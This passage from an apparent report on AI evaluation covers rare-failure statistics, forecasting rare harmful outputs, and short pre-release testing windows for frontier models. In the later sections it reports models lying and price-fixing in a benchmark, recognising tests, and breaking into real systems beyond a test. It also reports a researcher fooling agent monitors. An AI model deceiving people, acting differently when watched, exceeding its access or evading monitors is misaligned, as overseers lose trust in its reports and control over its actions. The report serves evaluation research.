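One possible reason, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article, is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. Checking a new evaluation takes longer because its designers have to run it on several models, read the transcripts and find out whether high scores reflect the ability they meant to measure. Sayash Kapoor, the first author of the HAL paper, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was no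 surprise.

METR's result concerns whole evaluations designed by models, but models can still help with parts of a design that people lead. Croxford and colleagues wrote the instructions for their automated judge themselves, then used GPT-4o and another AI tool to refine them. For their panel of AI graders, they had four models draft instructions for the model in charge and combined the drafts by hand. After testing, they had to simplify the combined version because the model in charge misinterpreted some of the wording and could not determine how many rounds of discussion to hold.

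Checking AI-written evaluation designs leaves less room to save time than checking AI-written grades. With 10,000 grades, people can read 100 and use them to correct the average. But a team that needs one good evaluation has to read every proposed design closely, and if all of them are poor, it has used specialists' time and still has to write the evaluation itself.

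## Proving that failures are rare: the miles a self-driving car must drive

If an evaluator grades every output correctly and finds nothing dangerous, how reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. The usual standard error does not work when there are no failures, so the evaluator needs a different bound on the failure rate. The clearest public account of that bound, and of how much testing it requires, comes from road tests of self-driving cars, where the failures that matter most are extremely rare.

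### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

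upper limit ≈ 3/n

An agent that completes 100 runs without a failure could still fail up to 3% of the time, and one that completes 1,000 could fail up to 0.3% of the time. With one failure in n runs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to about 6.3/n.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would need

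3.0 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 100 × 25 × 8,760 = 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, or 20 years.

Proving that the cars are better than people takes far longer. If h is the human death rate and r is the cars' true rate, the miles needed for 95% confidence and 80% power are

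n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

For cars that are 20% safer than people, r is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would take around 500 years to drive. About 99 people would die during the test, compared with 124 if people had driven the same distance. For cars that are only 5% safer, n is 215 billion miles.

Injuries and crashes are more common, so they take fewer miles to measure:

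| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. The first row's figures for injuries and crashes are optimistic, because no real fleet drives millions of miles without either.

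### Waymo's record

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, far too few to compare injuries or deaths. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly all of them in a taxi service that was already open to the public.

On the streets where Waymo operates, it is now largely settled that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,024 crashes that injured someone, while Waymo's cars were in about 183, or 82% fewer. Human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while Waymo's cars were in 3. With only three such crashes, Waymo's rate is uncertain, but the top of its 95% confidence interval is still about 15% of the human rate.

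Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Its total of 271.3 million miles is just short of the RAND figure. If nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, the upper limit on its death rate would be 3.0/271.3 million, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the national rate of 1.09 for human drivers. If one of the three most serious crashes was fatal, the limit would be about 1.75. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes motorways and snowy regions, while Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets in five warm urban areas.

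Waymo compiles and analyses these figures itself, though it uses crash reports that federal rules require. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The researchers had to discard about a quarter of the incident reports and judged only 22% of the rest serious enough for a person to have reported. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

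Waymo gathered this evidence by deploying its cars, so it could not have had it when it opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. Before each release, the company relies on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument backed by simulations and other tests. Its mileage total also combines many versions of the software. If the latest version had a rare new fault, hundreds of millions of miles driven with earlier versions would not reveal it.

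### Three million clean runs

The same bound applies to an AI model. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million runs without a failure. Those runs would cost $60 million for an agent that costs $20 per run, or $5.5 million at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84. For short answers that cost a cent each, the total would be $30,000, so the test is affordable for simple questions but not for long tasks.

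Errors in automated grading add to the work. If an automated judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, people have to read 3,000 flagged answers in 3 million runs. If the judge detects only 30% of real failures, the evaluator needs 10 million clean runs instead of 3 million.

A failure rate of one in a million is not a demanding standard for a popular model, because a service that handles a billion queries a day would still produce about 1,000 failures daily.

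The runs also have to be independent and typical of real use. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model's outputs are not always independent. Suppose an evaluator reaches 3 million runs by running each of 1,000 prompts 3,000 times. The result is precise for those prompts, but even if none of them causes a failure, as many as 3 in 1,000 of the prompts users write still could.

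### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to avoid this expense by measuring how close a model comes to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call that chance the query's elicitation probability, and they extrapolate from the queries where it is highest:

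1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of, say, 1,000 test queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads very small probabilities along a usable scale.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

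A straight line on this plot means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is three quarters:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | measured |
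| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵ (about 1 in 32,000) | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴ (about 1 in 2,400) | forecast |

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line here.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The average error across all settings was a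 factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of sampling answers. But a real attacker would accept any wording that worked. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

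Sampling removes much of the saving, however. Sampling a hundred answers to each of 900 queries produces 90,000 answers, as many as trying all 90,000 queries once. The forecast saves computation only if the evaluator can measure elicitation probabilities with less computation or extrapolates much further. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast for a deployment more than about a thousand times the size of the test, because finding the true answer would have cost too much.

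### When the forecast is too low

The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test includes every kind of query that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined both assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts almost always contains at least one. A line fitted to ordinary prompts cannot predict the effect of a different kind of attack.

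Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was again too low, for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high. The results probably differ because a model wrote all of Jones and colleagues' queries for a given substance from the same instructions, so those queries resembled each other more than real people's messages do.

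Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures fall on the line, instead of changing the forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

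### Making failures more common on purpose

A company that can see inside its model can measure small elicitation probabilities more cheaply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter the model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often. They sample answers from this unsafe version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer:

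weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the same answer from the unsafe version

The evaluator estimates the original model's failure rate by averaging the weights, counting every harmless answer as zero. Suppose 200 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful answer has a weight of 1/4,000. The estimate is 200/500 × 1/4,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator had taken 500 answers from the original model instead, they would probably all have been harmless, and the zero-failure bound would have shown only that the rate was below 0.6%.

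This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also showed that asking a question only once can miss most harmful behavior. When asked each of 313 harmful questions once, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. In 10,000 attempts at each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocent rewording changed the probabilities enormously. For one question to the model Phi-4, it raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

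Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which most external evaluators do not have, and it depends on an automated judge to recognise harm. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures could itself be dangerous. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version, and repeatedly shift their sampling towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

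Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the risk from unseen queries, with good results. But this was much easier than forecasting the risk from the queries of millions of people, because the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set and both apparently contained rewordings of the same 309 questions.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing alone could never show that aircraft control software is reliable enough. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

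They also considered whether having two teams write separate programs for the same job would reduce the testing needed. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But different programmers often go wrong on the same difficult cases, and measuring how often both programs fail together takes as much testing as before. An AI company would also be wrong to assume independence if it found that its model complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and its filter misses one in 1,000, and multiplied these to get one in a million, because a disguised request might get past both.

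Butler and Finelli's argument is sound within its scope, so any claim of very high reliability has to rest partly on something other than test results, for which there are four main candidates.

**Simulation** replaces slow or dangerous trials with cheap ones. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results assume that the simulated cars and people behave like real ones. The test also covers only crashes that people have had, and self-driving cars could crash in other ways.

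**Milder incidents** happen often enough to measure. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect passengers when a computer drives. About a million miles would then be enough. This assumes that a crash is about as likely to be fatal with a computer driving as with a person, but such ratios can change. In Waymo's figures, about 6% of the human drivers' injury crashes killed or seriously injured someone, compared with under 2% of Waymo's. Counting milder crashes would therefore have understated the safety benefit, but nobody could have known that in advance. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that near misses and real failures have the same causes.

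**Prior evidence**, such as a record with similar systems or an understanding of how the system works, can reduce the testing needed. Suppose experts are 90% sure that a model never fails in a certain way, and think that otherwise it fails once in a million runs. After 750,000 clean runs, their confidence should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−0.75)) = 95%

This takes a quarter of the 3 million runs the bound requires. But the result depends entirely on the 90%, which the test cannot check. Experience with older models is a weak basis for that figure if the new model can do things they could not.

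Staged release gathers evidence from real use while limiting the harm. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programmes, with rules that regulators would revise as results came in, and Waymo's expansion from one city to several followed much the same course. This approach relies on failures being noticed and on the early ones being tolerable. After n clean trials the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a release that then grows tenfold could cause roughly 30 failures before anyone has grounds to stop it. That may be acceptable for minor crashes, especially as human drivers are causing crashes in the meantime, but not when a single failure could start an epidemic.

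Failures of language models are also harder to notice than car crashes. A crash leaves damaged cars and a police report, and federal rules require companies to report it. Someone who gets a chatbot to help with a weapon has good reason to hide it, so a lack of known failures after release may only mean that nobody found them. And a company that has published a model's weights cannot return to a more limited release.

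## Days before a release: external testing of Claude and GPT models

Misuse of a language model is hard to notice after release, so testing it beforehand matters a lot. External evaluators usually get access only when the model is nearly finished. For recent models, they have had between three working days and about four weeks to run their tests.

### How long testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects public statements about how long outside testers had each model before its release. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so it may contain mistakes, but most entries quote a company's system card or an evaluator's report. The list leaves out models with no published duration, so the ones it includes may not be typical. The table gives the main entries since the start of 2025, plus a later one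 from METR.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
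| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These periods are hard to compare. METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, but had received a first version four weeks before the release. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, which included only six weekdays. OpenAI said METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days, while METR said three weeks. These could be the same period if OpenAI counted only working days. The AI Security Institute received Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive people,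 each had less than a week available.

Outside testers had much more time with some earlier models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and outsiders seem to have had about two and a half months with GPT-4o. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's models had days to do so, compared with months previously. In July 2026, Axios published *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, in which some testers made a similar complaint.

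The published figures don't show a steady decline in testing time, however. METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and three weeks with GPT-5 almost a year later. The early programmes also worked differently, inviting many individuals to probe successive versions by hand rather than having one organisation run a set of agent tests.

In its two 2026 evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos models, METR adapted to limited time. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, so the tests did not establish a limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

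For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its ten business days of access for a few tests of its own. Using Anthropic's scores saved METR the time of rerunning the benchmarks, but it also made METR's conclusion depend on Anthropic having run them properly and reported the results fully.

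### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how a tight schedule affected both outsiders and the company.

The AI Security Institute spent its three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but it was better at recognising tests when asked. When shown two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing.

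The institute therefore warned that the model might behave differently in real use. It added that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident of not being caught. By the zero-failure bound, 300 interactions without sabotage would still be compatible with a sabotage rate of 1%, and the bound does not account for a model that behaves well because it suspects a test.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested for cyber and biological risks and, according to miclchen, had one week to do so. Andon Labs ran Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 achieved the best score so far, but it also fixed prices with other players and lied to suppliers and customers. It had been instructed to do what it takes to maximise profits, which may partly explain this behaviour. Andon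 Labs had designed the benchmark mainly to measure ability, but could find the behaviour quickly because the test already existed and still worked.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of the model on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January, which left at most eight working days before the release. miclchen reports that Apollo had less time than those dates imply. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and stated that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

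The model's awareness of being tested made Apollo's existing tests uninformative, and Apollo had too little time to replace them before the release. If the model had taken the tests for real situations, a week or so might have been enough. With several more weeks, Apollo could have tried new experiments, but the model might have recognised those as tests too. Apollo did not say in its summary how long the work would have taken or whether it had asked Anthropic to wait.

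The institute's figures give some reason to think that extra time would have helped. Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned being tested in the institute's scenarios and often did so in Apollo's, so the problem seems to depend partly on how the test is designed. However, Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.6 often recognised a test without mentioning it, so the model's silence does not necessarily mean that it believed a scenario was real.

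Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and checked whether its behaviour changed, which outsiders usually can't do. For this problem, access to the model's internal activity might have helped Apollo as much as more time would have.

Apollo's decision was sensible, because a clean result from tests the model had recognised could have given false reassurance. But it left the public with no assessment from Apollo when Anthropic released the model.

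### Anthropic's own deadline

Anthropic's staff were also working "under time pressure", and used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could have used this work to influence its own evaluation. Staff in a hurry may also accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Anthropic thinks the risk was small, partly because models trained by its usual methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals. It also notes that it found no such goals in Opus 4.6. This second argument is partly circular, because some of the evidence may have come from software that the model had helped repair.

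Technical problems and limited time also led Anthropic to skip three of the 40 exercises in the Cybench security benchmark. This probably made no difference, because the model solved all 37 of the others when given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic had already concluded that Cybench was too easy to measure further progress.

### What a short window removes

Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators who have one to three weeks to test a model can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing benchmarks and try known ways around the model's safeguards, but they usually have no time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong.

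New tests matter most when the old ones are too easy for a model, as with Mythos 5, but they can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular security benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. He said EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and no company could order and build it within a few days.

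Debugging and repeat runs require less creativity but still take time, as METR's time horizon measurements show. An evaluator with three working days may have to either report a suspicious failure without further checks or leave it out.

Testers who rush elicitation can miss a large part of a model's ability. In one of Anthropic's tests of how much Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of code, the model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a skilled person about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Testers with time for only the standard scaffold would therefore have concluded that the model could do slightly less than a working day of skilled work, when it could do more than a working week's.

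A short window can also keep evaluators from testing the version the public will use. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and the AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6. The institute later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model, but such a check requires more time and access.

### Shared and limited access

Even during the testing window, evaluators may not be able to use the model as much as they want. Researchers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model with other testers. They quickly reach the company's usage cap, and extra money doesn't help.

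Suppose a company allows 2 million tokens a minute and four groups share them equally. Each group gets 720 million tokens a day, enough for about 14 agent runs of 50 million tokens. The AI Security Institute's full set of narrow cyber tasks takes 535 runs:

| Tokens per run | Runs per day | Days for 535 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 14 | 37 |
| 10 million | 72 | 7.4 |
| 2.5 million | 288 | 1.9 |

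These times are upper bounds, since many agents succeed before using their whole budget. But evaluators with three days would be tempted to choose the smallest budget, which underestimates ability on long tasks the most.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because testing is voluntary. Companies can refuse access, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". They therefore have reason not to complain publicly about a short window or insist on a delay.

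### Why companies limit access

For companies, longer testing takes staff to supervise outsiders, increases the danger of leaks, and can delay releases, according to Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators may need a version of the model without safeguards, which someone could misuse or steal. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another.

Several incidents in 2026 showed the security worry is reasonable. In the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had given it internet access, which was then its standard practice, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

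Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. To look for more cases, Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts.

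METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

These incidents justify strict controls on outside testing, but they are a weak argument for short windows, because evaluators are more likely to catch a configuration mistake if they have time to check their setup. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of what each tester does, confidentiality agreements and a single employee who coordinates the evaluation. They think these would probably deal with most of the security and staffing problems.

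Delay is harder to avoid. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. Four weeks of external testing after the model was finished would have taken more than a third of that time. Starting earlier avoids the delay, but the model may then change so much that the results no longer apply. The public sources give no estimate of what a month's delay would cost a company, so that cost is hard to compare with the value of the extra testing.

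### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should test models while companies are still training them. A capable model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal testing, and an evaluator who starts a week before the release would be too late to prevent it.

Early testing would also allow time to write and debug new tests. But further training changes what a model can do, so early results may not apply to the released version. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 and found that some were stronger in biology and others in cyber security or autonomous work. As a precaution, it used the highest score of any version.

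Evaluators could do the slow work on an early version and use the last few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one. Apollo could then have discovered in December that the model recognised Apollo's scenarios, which would have left several weeks to write better ones. Evaluators could still miss a new ability that the model gains in the last stage of training if the repeated tests don't cover it.

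### Evaluators inside the company

Giving evaluators permanent access is another way to avoid a rush before each release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can remove information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

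Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had spent several weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, acting in place of a model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. Evaluators could not have done this work in three days with remote access to a model.

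METR staff were at Anthropic again from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 140 working days, so an evaluator with only three days would need about 46 people to do the same amount of work.

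In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

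Anthropic also kept control over what METR studied, and partway through dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access, which supports Chan's point about voluntary testing.

Money is a smaller problem for METR than it once was. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Smaller evaluators, though, may not be able to place staff inside several companies at once. The autumn assessment measured the pace of research rather than whether a particular model was safe to release, so nobody yet knows how much permanent access improves testing before a release.

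### Reviewing the company's risk report

Evaluators can also review a company's own account of its risks. METR has done this for Anthropic since October 2025, when METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

A review can happen at any time, so it may come too late to affect a release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerned Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the report for review on 3 March, almost four weeks after releasing the model.

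On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The report covers models as of 15 July, including one Anthropic was using only internally, which testing tied to public releases would have missed. By the time the review appeared, the assessment was more than three months old and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

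Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight", and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have believed.

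Reading the report was therefore enough to find gaps in Anthropic's argument and to see which part of it the conclusion depended on. Knowing this is useful because an argument based on a model's limited abilities becomes weaker with each new model. But the reviewers could not check whether Anthropic had run its tests properly, or find a behaviour that its staff had missed. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This problem had stopped Apollo in January, and reading a report cannot resolve it.

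Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. The publication of such a critical review suggests that this right had little effect here, although a right to veto could still make evaluators more cautious from the start.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the same report's section on the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

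*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related difference between the two versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but readers of the public version could not have known how close it was to 2.

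Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators are ready to act as auditors. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks because it learned to pass them in training. Better access would give evaluators time to develop such methods, but until they do, even a team with an office inside the company will have to rely heavily on its own judgement.

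## How much testing the law can demand: the European Union's rules

External evaluators have mostly tested models by invitation, on terms set by the companies. In the European Union, the AI Act now makes some testing compulsory. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. These companies must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

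The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what companies agree to do if they sign. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show in some other way that it obeys the Act. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed.

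### What the Code asks for

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, companies run light tests throughout a model's life, for example each time training reaches a certain stage. These tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standard. Before releasing a model, a company has to carry out a full assessment of at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

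Appendix 3 describes the resources that evaluators should have, whether they work for the company or outside it:

| Resource | What the Code asks for | Figure in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| Computing | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | None |
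| Staff | Adequate numbers, with both technical skill and knowledge of the risk | For example, a PhD or three years of relevant work |
| Engineering | Enough to find and fix bugs or refusals that lower a model's scores | None |
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards | None |

The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of an appropriate period, although Charnock and colleagues at one point call it a requirement. A company could argue that a familiar automated test needs less time, and the regulator could argue that a new method needs more. Even so, four weeks is longer than nearly all the recent testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed.

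METR could measure a time horizon in 20 business days, but that is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which participants worked for eight weeks. The Code lists uplift studies among the methods a company might use, but a company that wants to run a long study would have to use an earlier version of the model.

The Code sets a standard for elicitation but no minimum computing budget. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve, and must match the scaffolds and tools the company expects people to use. Almost any attacker could afford runs of 50 million tokens, so a company that stopped its cyber tests at 2.5 million would probably fall short. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published practice with this part of the Code, and its examples include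 flexible token limits in cyber tests.

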